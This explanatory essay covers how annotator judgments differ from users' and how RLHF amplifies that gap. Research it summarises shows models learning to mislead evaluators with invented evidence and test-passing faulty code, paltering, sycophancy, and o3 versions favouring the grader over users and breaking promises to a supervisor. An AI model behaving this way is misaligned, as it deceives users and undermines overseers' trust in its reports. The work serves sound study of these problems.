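Developers use guidelines to tell annotators what counts as a good answer. Without a shared understanding, annotators' judgments can differ a lot from the developers'. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an early language-model project in which freelance annotators chose the best of four texts. They agreed with the researchers only 38 percent of the time on a sentiment task and 46 percent on summaries. Guessing would have given 25 percent. The researchers agreed with each other only 60 percent of the time on a small set of tasks, which suggests that they hadn't settled what they wanted either.

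Better guidelines can bring annotators' judgments closer to the developer's, but this brings them closer to users' judgments only if the developer knows what users want. If the developer tells annotators that a good medical answer always recommends seeing a doctor, they will agree with one another more. The reward model will then learn the developer's rule, whether or not it suits a user asking about a rash.

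### Teaching people to fit the formula

Developers usually look for a formula that describes how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead changed how people choose so that their choices would fit the formula.

Participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. Each move subtracted 1 point, a coin added 1 and reaching the destination added 50. The researchers taught everyone these values beforehand. One formula assumes people prefer the clip with more points ("partial return"). Another assumes they prefer the clip with better decisions, measured by how far each move falls short of the best one available ("regret"). The two formulas can favor different clips. For example, a vehicle that turns away from its destination to collect coins may earn more points during the clip than one that heads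 straight there but hasn't yet arrived, even though turning away is the worse decision.

The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards one formula or the other. First, they displayed each clip's points or regret without telling people to use the number. Second, they taught people to calculate the number, and in one version they then tested them on a different game. Third, they changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making".

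| Change | People per group | Choices moved towards points? | Choices moved towards good decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number displayed | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Question wording | 9 | Yes, slightly | No clear change |

A further experiment added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to make people consider where the vehicle was likely to end up. The only clear effect was an unintended shift towards judging decisions. The groups were small, so the results for wording are tentative, but they suggest that developers can't assume a new question will have the effect they want.

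Showing annotators the true score isn't practical for most training, since a developer who could calculate it wouldn't need annotators. People also don't always follow the score. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics study, five volunteers saw the true score above each clip as a guide for close calls. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the lower-scoring clip because the movement in the higher-scoring one looked clumsy.

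Such changes can improve the measurement or create the preference being measured, depending on what question people would otherwise have answered. When asked "Which path do you prefer?", some people may compare the points and others the driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying a ticket is still a poor decision. Asking specifically about the result or the decision makes a choice easier to interpret. This improves the measurement, provided the developer also knows which of the two the system should learn.

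Training people to follow a rule is riskier. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed only how people expressed their values, not the values themselves. The claim is reasonable in their experiment because they had taught everyone the point values and could check whether the reward model recovered them. Nobody has such point values for a chat assistant. If annotators learn to follow the formula, their choices will fit it better even if they previously had no preference, or a different one.

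Even in the game, a closer fit to the formula didn't always produce a better reward function. People trained to compare points made choices that matched the points formula more closely, but the reward functions learned from their choices performed worse than those learned from untrained people's choices. The researchers attribute this to limits on what the points formula can recover. Without training in either rule, people already tended to judge the decisions, so training them to compare points taught them to ignore something they cared about. For a chat assistant, the useful test would be whether the training makes annotators' choices better at predicting users' choices.

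## Judging an answer without living with its consequences

Even an annotator who reads the question carefully and has a clear opinion can be in a very different position from the user. She has no personal stake in the answer and doesn't know what happens after somebody uses it.

### What people say they would pay

Researchers have measured the effect of having no stake most thoroughly in decisions about money, by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they actually pay. The difference is a form of hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice has real consequences.

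*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2019) pooled 115 comparisons, from 77 studies, between what people said they would pay and what they would really pay. People overstated by 21 percent on average, so someone who would really pay €10 for a product would say about €12. The bias was larger for expensive products and specialty goods.

Other estimates are higher. In 28 older valuation studies, the median ratio of stated to actual value was 1.35, but some ratios were far above that. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which draws on 462 observations from 87 studies, puts the overstatement at a factor of two. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers average such lopsided data. Ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.5 and 4.85, for example, have a median of 1.35 and a mean of 2.

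If people overstated the value of everything by 21 percent, a developer could still tell which option they liked best, but a bias that differs between options can change the ranking. Suppose people would really pay €12 for a plain lamp and €10 for a designer one, but overstate the first by 10 percent and the second by 40 percent. They will say €13.20 and €14, and the developer will wrongly conclude that they prefer the designer lamp.

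Long answers could get higher ratings in the same way, because annotators can approve of thoroughness without giving anything up, much as people gave more to charity when they hadn't earned the money.

Asking people to choose among products doesn't reliably stop them from overstating what they would pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods, which infer what people would pay from such choices, overstated it more than asking for a price did. Marketing researchers had commonly assumed that indirect methods were more accurate. In the older valuation studies, however, choice-based questions seemed to reduce the bias. Researchers also try to adjust answers without giving people a stake in them, either by warning people about the bias beforehand ("cheap talk") or by discounting answers that people aren't sure of (certainty corrections).

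### One mouse or five

Moral questions are harder to test this way, because researchers can't make the consequences real without hurting somebody. In the standard trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) describes a version with mice.

Each student entered a laboratory with two cages wired to an electroshock machine. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice in one cage would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse in the other cage. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. Of the 192 students in the laboratory, 16 percent did not press the button, while 34 percent of 83 others who only read about the situation said they would not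 press it.

Both groups had also rated, on a five-point scale, how appropriate it was to sacrifice one to save several in ten trolley-style dilemmas. Each extra point multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14 among students who read about the mice and by 1.35 among those who faced the cages, though the researchers couldn't distinguish the second result from no relationship at all. The ratings did predict how much doubt and discomfort students felt about the real decision.

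The real version had a running timer and an experimenter in the background, so it differed from the written one in more than its consequences. Students also said afterwards that they had been, on average, 55 percent sure no shock would come. Bostyn and colleagues point out that only 12 had been certain of this, and that leaving out the sceptics didn't change the results. Even so, the experiment compares an imagined decision with one that many students thought might be fake.

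*Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (Bostyn and Roets, 2019) answers objections from four published commentaries. Evans and Brandt made the most damaging objection, that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. When they tested the difference between 2.14 and 1.35 directly, it wasn't significant. Bostyn and Roets accepted this, but replied that the test had less than a 50 percent chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference. The study therefore can't establish that ordinary dilemmas predict real choices less well than they predict imagined ones. The comparison of 34 with 16 percent doesn't depend on that test.

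Plunkett and Greene combined the ratings differently and found a borderline link between them and the real choices. They also argued that trolley dilemmas exist to study how moral thinking works, not to predict who will do what. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, objected that the mouse experiment wasn't the first comparison of its kind and criticised its use of deception. In their own earlier work, participants decided who would lose a benefit such as a donated meal. Bostyn and Roets consider this quite different from inflicting pain on an animal in the same room.

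Later experiments found more of a link between hypothetical and real choices. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn and other colleagues had 794 people decide whether two volunteers would receive a painful shock or a third would instead, this time with real shocks. Answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what people did, although Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

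In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) replaced the lives at stake in trolley dilemmas with other participants' $1 bonuses. The 301 participants had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier. Those who had consistently chosen the smaller loss were 13 percentage points more likely to choose it again with real money. But people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking had been less likely to choose the smaller loss in the hypothetical dilemmas, and were more likely to when the money was real. This reversal is hard to interpret because the stakes also changed from lives to money. It does suggest that a model that learned from hypothetical cases which kinds of people make which choices could get the pattern backwards for real ones.

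### What this means for value data

Some developers collect judgements about invented moral cases to teach a system what people value. If the system is supposed to predict behaviour, the mouse experiment suggests that these judgements could make its predictions less accurate, because the share of people who refused to act was twice as high in the written version. In *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012), people chose between money for themselves and sparing someone else pain, and they were more willing to cause harm for profit when the choice was real. Hypothetical answers exaggerated people's reluctance to do harm in both experiments, even though the harm served the greater good in the first and the participants themselves in the second, so the bias may run in the same direction elsewhere.

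As in the bargaining game, the artificial choices may still be the better guide to how an AI system should act. Students who pressed the button often seemed apologetic afterwards, according to Medical Xpress' *People make different moral choices in imagined versus real-life situations* (2018). In the same article, Bostyn suggested that people can pick the most socially acceptable option in hypothetical scenarios because they "do not have to live with the consequences". Socially acceptable conduct may be exactly what people want from a machine. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang similarly argued in their commentary on the mouse study that few people will ever face a trolley problem, but everybody judges those who do.

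Invented cases also tend to leave out what happened before. In the experiment with human volunteers, participants faced the same choice twice, and about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. Bostyn writes that the first decision did not predict the second. These findings can both be true, because if 80 percent of people redirect the shock each time, regardless of what they did before, 32 percent will switch. A dataset that presents each case once, with no history, can't teach a system that fairness over time matters to people.

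More realistic cases may help. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* warns that extreme situations may not trigger people's normal ways of thinking. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* presents dilemmas based on historical events, which participants found more realistic and engaging than trolley problems. Still, people judging a historical decision don't have to live with its consequences.

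### Rating the conversation or the purchase

Annotators usually judge an answer before anyone has used it, so they have to guess how useful it will be. The answer itself can distort that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with chatbots that advise shoppers, and tried a remedy called hindsight simulation, in which the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before giving feedback.

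In simplified form, the two kinds of feedback measure

immediate value = sum of (probability the customer now gives each outcome × its value)

hindsight value = sum of (probability of each outcome in the simulation × its value)

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the listing doesn't give the resolution. Only 20 percent of such televisions have 8K. Buying one that does is worth 1 to her, and buying one that doesn't is worth −1. If the chatbot claims that the television has 8K and she is 95 percent sure it does, the immediate value of buying it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, but the hindsight value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know and she buys nothing, both values are 0. Immediate feedback therefore rewards the unsupported claim, while hindsight feedback rewards the honest answer. The simulator generates the outcome without access to the conversation,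 so the chatbot can't improve the outcome by sounding confident.

In the experiments, the chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer, played by another AI model, couldn't. The customer talked to the chatbots of two stores, decided whether to buy anything, and then picked the store with the better service. For immediate feedback, it chose straight after the conversations. For hindsight feedback, it first learned whether its purchase met its needs. Each task used 10,000 comparisons for training. The researchers scored real usefulness as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. If the product had it, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

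With one of the training methods, immediate feedback produced a chatbot with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average usefulness of −0.71, meaning that customers would, on average, have done better to buy nothing. Hindsight feedback lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised usefulness to 0.18. Restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people on Prolific shop with one of two trained chatbots.

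| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from decisions to return the item | 64% | 23% |

Right after the conversation, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second one.

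These shoppers weren't really buying televisions, though, and the researchers told them what they needed. They learned the outcome but didn't have to live with it, so it's unclear how much angrier a real customer would be. The training feedback also came entirely from an AI model. To check it, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model every time. But ten scenarios are few, and these people apparently chose between the stores before learning any outcome, so the check is weak evidence about hindsight feedback.

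The larger limit is that the consequences are simulated. This hardly matters in a shop, because a product either has the feature or it doesn't. Usefulness stayed positive, at 0.12, even when the researchers used the small chatbot's underlying model as the simulator. They argue that a simulator's mistakes do little damage because the chatbot can't influence them. That removes the chatbot's incentive to mislead customers about the outcome, but the simulation can still be wrong. If a simulator wrongly assumes that every rash clears up within days, hindsight feedback will train the system to tell people to wait.

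The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues show that if the evaluator sees only the first N steps of what follows, the error in comparing two systems is at most

γ^(N+1) × (largest reward − smallest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is how much each step counts relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and each step is worth between 0 and 1, stopping after 10 steps allows an error of up to 3.1, and stopping after 50 steps allows about 0.05. A purchase shows its worth almost at once, but advice about changing careers may take years. The researchers acknowledge that long chains of consequences will need a more elaborate simulation.

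Even someone who knows the actual outcome can miss a mistake. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. The customer got the racks she wanted and never found out about the cheaper model. Real customers often don't find out either, so waiting for real consequences would not have revealed the mistake.

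### Wrong answers that convince

Unlike the shoppers, who couldn't check the chatbot's claims before buying, the evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) could check what the model told them. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could read the passage, and a model argued for one of the answers. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases.

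The researchers compared each model before and after training on human approval or an imitation of it. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One learned from Chatbot Arena, a site where people enter their own questions and pick the better of two answers. The other learned from people who had judged answers to reading questions of this kind without a time limit.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
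|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. In the second row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

The models learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In the programming task, evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. It learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests and were harder to read.

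These evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgement on the reading task and $1.50 for a wrong one, so they had a reason to be accurate. Paying annotators for accuracy therefore isn't enough if they lack the time or means to check. The Chatbot Arena result shows that people judging answers to their own questions can also produce a misleading reward. Both models were small by current standards, so the effect may be larger or smaller today.

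*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured four kinds of language that can mislead without being false: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. After a model was trained on feedback, more than 80 percent of its responses received the top satisfaction rating, and all four kinds of language became more common in a shopping test.

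Better recruitment of annotators wouldn't necessarily help here, because a hurried user may approve of the same wrong answer as a hurried annotator, just as users of a live product may reward flattery. The annotator's approval then predicts the user's approval well, and in that sense has high ecological validity, but both are poor measures of the answer's quality.

### One reply in a long conversation

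In many annotation tools, annotators choose the better next reply in a conversation. The conversation stops there, so they can't see how the user would have responded. Suppose a user writes that she is thinking of leaving her job. One reply gives her a full list of things to consider, and the other asks what has changed at work. The list looks more helpful on its own, but the question might lead to better advice three turns later.

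Small effects also accumulate. If a chatbot's lecturing makes 5 percent of the remaining users quit after each reply, about 40 percent will be left after 18 replies. But an annotator comparing two single replies would see only a slight difference in tone.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments*, score replies by how the conversation ends. Their system generates three replies at a time and continues the conversation with a simulated user, for up to 25 turns in emotional support conversations and 15 in requests for charity donations. A support conversation succeeds if the user has expressed all her negative thoughts and feelings by the end. A donation conversation scores higher the more the user decides to give, up to $2. A reply scores higher when the conversations that follow from it tend to end well.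 Training then favours the higher-scoring reply in each pair of replies.

They report that this made the models more engaging, both in automated tests and in people's judgements. They didn't measure how often annotators judging a single turn would have picked the same reply, so the size of the single-turn error is still unknown. A developer could estimate it by having annotators choose between two replies, continuing both conversations with real users, and checking which conversation ended better.

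The developer would still have to decide what counts as a better ending. A larger donation is a success for the charity, but the donor may regret it the next day. The simulation also follows only one user response to each reply, whereas a real person might answer the same question gratefully one evening and close the window the next.

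## How a reward model carries the gap into the trained system

Training pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly, so a modest difference between annotators' choices and users' choices can become a large difference in how the system behaves.

### What more labels can't fix

The reward learned from annotators is the reward that users' choices would give, plus two errors:

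learned reward(A) = users' reward(A) + b(A, s) + noise

The term b is the error due to the setting s, and the noise comes from the limited number of comparisons. In the invented example from earlier, 70 percent of annotators prefer the longer answer, but only 45 percent of users do when working on their own tasks. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the longer answer leads by 0.85 among annotators and trails by 0.20 among users. The setting error therefore adds 1.05 to the longer answer's lead.

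The margin of error around the annotators' 0.85 is about ±0.43 with 100 comparisons and about ±0.04 with 10,000. The additional comparisons make the estimate of the annotators' preference much more precise, but bring it no closer to the users' −0.20.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues that strain on annotators, for example from reading distressing material, can bias preference data in a way that collecting more comparisons doesn't correct. Suppose strain affects a fifth of all comparisons and makes annotators 15 points more likely to choose a soothing answer in those comparisons. The overall share of soothing choices then rises by 3 points, regardless of sample size. Annotators who share an employer and a schedule may also err in similar ways, which makes a large workforce less informative. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and their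 answers correlate at 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. These figures are illustrative. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and nobody has shown that strain changes preference data.

Extra labels bring diminishing returns even without a setting error. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much training can improve the true reward:

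largest gain ≈ constant × √(the smaller of ln M and K)

M is the number of comparisons, and K is how far the policy may move from where it started. If K is large enough not to matter, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40 percent.

One experiment tested the effect of adding more labels, using a large reward model in place of human annotators. The large model chose between pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from its choices, and the large model then scored the answers that the smaller ones ranked highest. The results closely followed the predicted curve of diminishing returns, although a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well. The trend also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels. But because the same model supplied the labels and judged the results, the experiment did not test what happens when annotators and users differ. A developer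 in that situation faces the same diminishing returns, and the extra labels also bring the reward model closer to the annotators' preferences instead of the users'.

### From a score to a probability

When developers train the policy, they usually try to maximise

average learned reward − β × distance from the starting policy

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the answers the new policy gives. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't bring any further improvement, so r(A) − β × ln(new probability / old probability) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

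new probability of A = old probability of A × exp(r(A)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers, training multiplies the old odds by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to give the longer or the shorter answer. The table shows how often the trained policy gives the longer one.

| β | Reward learned from annotators | Reward learned from users | Gap |
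|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| 0.5 | 84% | 40% | 44 points |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 12% | 88 points |

At a β of 1, the policy reproduces the split in the data. As β falls, it moves towards the answer the majority prefers, and here the two majorities prefer different answers. Even if it were trained on the users' own data, a weakly penalised policy would give the longer answer only 12 percent of the time, although 45 percent of users want it.

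Small errors grow too. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the setting raises the share of judgments favouring one answer from 50 to 53 percent, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.12. At a β of 0.1, the policy would give that answer 77 percent of the time.

A β of 0.1 is not unusually low, since *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly used 0.05. But the effect of β depends on the reward scale, and real training only approximates the optimum, so these percentages show the direction of the effect better than its size.

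### Errors that cancel and errors that grow

An error in the reward model does no harm if it shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount, even if that amount differs between prompts. The shift drops out of the policy because the normalizing constant Z cancels it, just as it drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula. For example, it doesn't matter if annotators find every answer about tax equally dull.

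Annotators who sometimes guess at random cause a milder problem. Guessing pulls every share towards 50 percent and so shrinks the reward differences, but it doesn't change which answer scores higher. The developer can partly compensate with a lower β.

A reward model's errors are harmful when they are tied to something the policy can change about its answers, such as length, tone or confidence. Lambert lists several such biases in preference data, including one towards answers that begin well. He considers length and formatting biases easier to detect and correct than sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user.

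Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact condition for when training makes a behaviour more common:

change in frequency = covariance(behaviour, exp(r/β)) / average of exp(r/β)

Both the covariance and the average are taken over the starting policy's answers. A behaviour spreads if the answers that show it tend to have a higher exp(r/β), which mostly means a higher reward. How common the behaviour was at the start also matters. If the starting policy gives the longer answer only 1 percent of the time, the annotators' reward raises this to about 5 percent at a β of 0.5 and to 98 percent at a β of 0.1, so strong optimisation can make even a rare behaviour common.

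A behaviour can earn a lower average reward even if annotators usually prefer it. Suppose they choose an agreeable answer over a corrective one 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth, where the agreeable answer is dangerously wrong. The agreeable answers then get a slightly lower average reward than the corrective ones, because the strong rejection in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preferences in the other nine.

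Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The researchers then used a method called best-of-N, in which a model writes N answers to each prompt and the one with the highest reward score is kept. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

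They also derive the smallest correction that stops a behaviour from becoming more common, which is a penalty subtracted from the reward of every answer that shows it. In the example, the penalty for the longer answer would be 0.85, and the policy would stay at 50 percent. That is much closer to what users want than 84 percent, but the correction only preserves the starting policy's habits. Finding out that users slightly prefer the shorter answer would still take data from users.

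### Overoptimisation

Before this work on sycophancy, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect reward. The researchers used one large reward model as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels. As they optimised a policy against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell, a decline they called overoptimisation.

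For best-of-N, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (a − c × d)

where d is the square root of the divergence from the starting policy, and a and c depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = a/(2c), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. The researchers chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies barely did better than chance. A penalty for leaving the starting policy didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. It worked like stopping the training earlier.

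Random error alone can't easily explain the decline in the gold score. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score selects for both quality and luck. If the noise has half the variance of the gold reward, a third of the apparent gain is luck, but the gold score still rises. For it to fall, the proxy's errors must have some other pattern that the policy can exploit.

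Overoptimisation also occurs when developers train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve there. Smaller models, and models kept close to the starting policy, relied more on simple features such as length.

The gold model supplied the labels in the 2022 experiments, so the decline happened without any difference in setting. An error caused by the setting adds to the problem and is harder to notice. Gao and colleagues could see the gold score fall, but a developer who checks the trained system with the same annotators in the same tool may see approval keep rising after users have started to like the answers less.

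Developers partly address overoptimisation by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, because a reward model is more reliable on answers like those it learned from. Lambert notes that Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Collecting in stages keeps the answers up to date, but b stays in the data if every stage uses the same annotation tool.

### Whether benchmark scores predict the result

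Training a policy to test a reward model is expensive, so developers usually rely on benchmarks. These contain prompts with better and worse answers, and the score is how often the reward model ranks the better answer higher. A good score is useful only if it predicts how well the trained policy performs.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, could predict how people would rate language models trained with different reward models. They used nine reward models to train nine copies of the same small language model, and put the copies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes on their answers without knowing which model had written them. Four of the nine copies scored no higher than the original model. How often a reward model agreed with earlier human votes best predicted its copy's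 success, and the benchmark's overall correlation with the results was .77. An older benchmark, RewardBench, correlated negatively with the results. A reward model's score in its weakest subject predicted the result better than its average score, perhaps because the trained copy exploits whatever the reward model judges badly.

With only nine models, a correlation of .77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .2 to .95. Both the earlier votes and the votes that decided the result came from Chatbot Arena. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model that predicts Arena visitors' preferences well can train a system that Arena visitors like, but not that the system would suit people who use it at work. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the results for style, the human-preference scores predicted them slightly less well, while scores based on factual correctness predicted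 them as well as before, so some of the agreement between the two sets of votes was probably about style.

Malik and colleagues tested many more reward models. Their benchmark, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of them from real conversations with chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at .87 with how well the model picked the best of 16 answers on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. *RM-Bench* (2024) had found a similar relationship for mathematics and code.

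The score predicted training results much less well. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models and found that very poor reward models gave poor results, but that those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about equally good policies. Results dropped sharply, even for some of the top scorers, if the reward model came from a different family of models than the policy or had learned from different kinds of prompts than those used in training. They conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient, and they advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than using the finished model as is.

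Most of these tests have correct answers, so they can't show whether a reward model has learned annotators' taste instead of users'. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) comes closer by checking reward models against individual people's preferences. It reports that its scores predict the quality of the resulting answers considerably better than other benchmarks do, both when the reward model picks the best of N answers and when it is used for training.

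### When the setting hardly matters

Reward models with quite different scores produced equally good policies, which is encouraging. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had already noted that a good policy often doesn't need a perfectly accurate reward model. If one answer is clearly better, an error caused by the artificial setting has to be very large to change the outcome.

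Suppose accuracy is worth 4 points to users, so that 98 percent of them would choose an accurate answer over an otherwise identical inaccurate one. If the policy starts out equally likely to give either answer, training with a β of 0.5 makes it give the accurate one over 99.9 percent of the time. If annotators undervalued accuracy by 1 point, it would still do so 99.8 percent of the time. An error of about the same size reversed the result for length only because users hardly cared about length.

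Most prompts have more than two possible answers, though. Suppose there are four, covering every combination of accurate or inaccurate and long or short, and the starting policy is equally likely to give each one. The annotators' reward makes nearly all the answers accurate, as users want, but it also makes 84 percent of them long, when the users' reward would make only 40 percent long. Clear differences in quality rule out the worse answers, but the setting error can still determine which of the remaining answers the policy favors. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, more comparisons will be between answers of similar quality, so the setting will matter more.

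### When the policy learns what the grader wants

The policy described so far has only learned habits that happen to score well. A capable model might also learn to predict what the grader, the process that scores its answers in training, rewards. Its behaviour could then change whenever it predicts that the grader rewards something else.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in four saved versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The versions came from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents stated that OpenAI's grader rewards single quotation marks in computer code while users prefer double ones. For another copy, they stated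 the reverse. Both choices work equally well, so the researchers could measure

grader gap = share of single quotes when the grader wants them − share when users want them

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. Using two opposite copies matters because a model that learns only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too. The researchers repeated the test with two other coding habits, and with OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law in place of the users.

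Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early versions to the late ones. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not just become more obedient to everyone. The gap in the grader's favour clearly grew on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the results were mixed on the other two.

In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and it then turned out that the task couldn't be finished without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

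| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

If the researchers had tested the late version only under the second set of documents, it would have looked more honest than the early one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a simpler case. When a user asked a late version for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

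To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests when Redwood Research trained them. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points in one, compared with 33 in the original model, and 15 in the other, compared with 2. The method therefore detects a real difference, although the evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks.

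This resembles the problem Orne described in human participants, who worked out what the experimenter expected and did it. A model that does the same could behave well in an annotation tool because it detects signs that it is being graded, and its behaviour there would then poorly predict its behaviour in deployment. But the documents described an automatic grader of computer code, so the experiment doesn't show whether models learn to detect human annotators and adapt to their preferences in the same way.

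## Feedback gathered from people using the product

Learning from users' reactions avoids several weaknesses of annotation, because users ask their own questions and act on the answers. But most users never react, and those who do may be reacting to something other than the quality of the answer.

### From reactions to training labels

| What the user does | Usual training label | What else it could mean |
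|---|---|---|
| Adds a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down | 1 or 0 for that answer | The user is ending the conversation on a warm note |
| Picks one of two answers that the product displays together | A preferred to B | The user clicked at random to get on with her task |
| Writes a follow-up message | Satisfied, neutral or dissatisfied, as classified by an AI model | The user is angry at a refusal that was right |
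| Continues the conversation | 1 or 0 for the last answer | The answer failed and the user is trying again |
| Comes back the following week | 1 or 0 for the user's earlier experience | The user's employer provides no other tool |

A choice between two answers fits the Bradley-Terry formula directly. The other signals concern a single answer, so developers usually train a classifier to estimate the probability that an answer will get a certain reaction, and use that probability as the reward.

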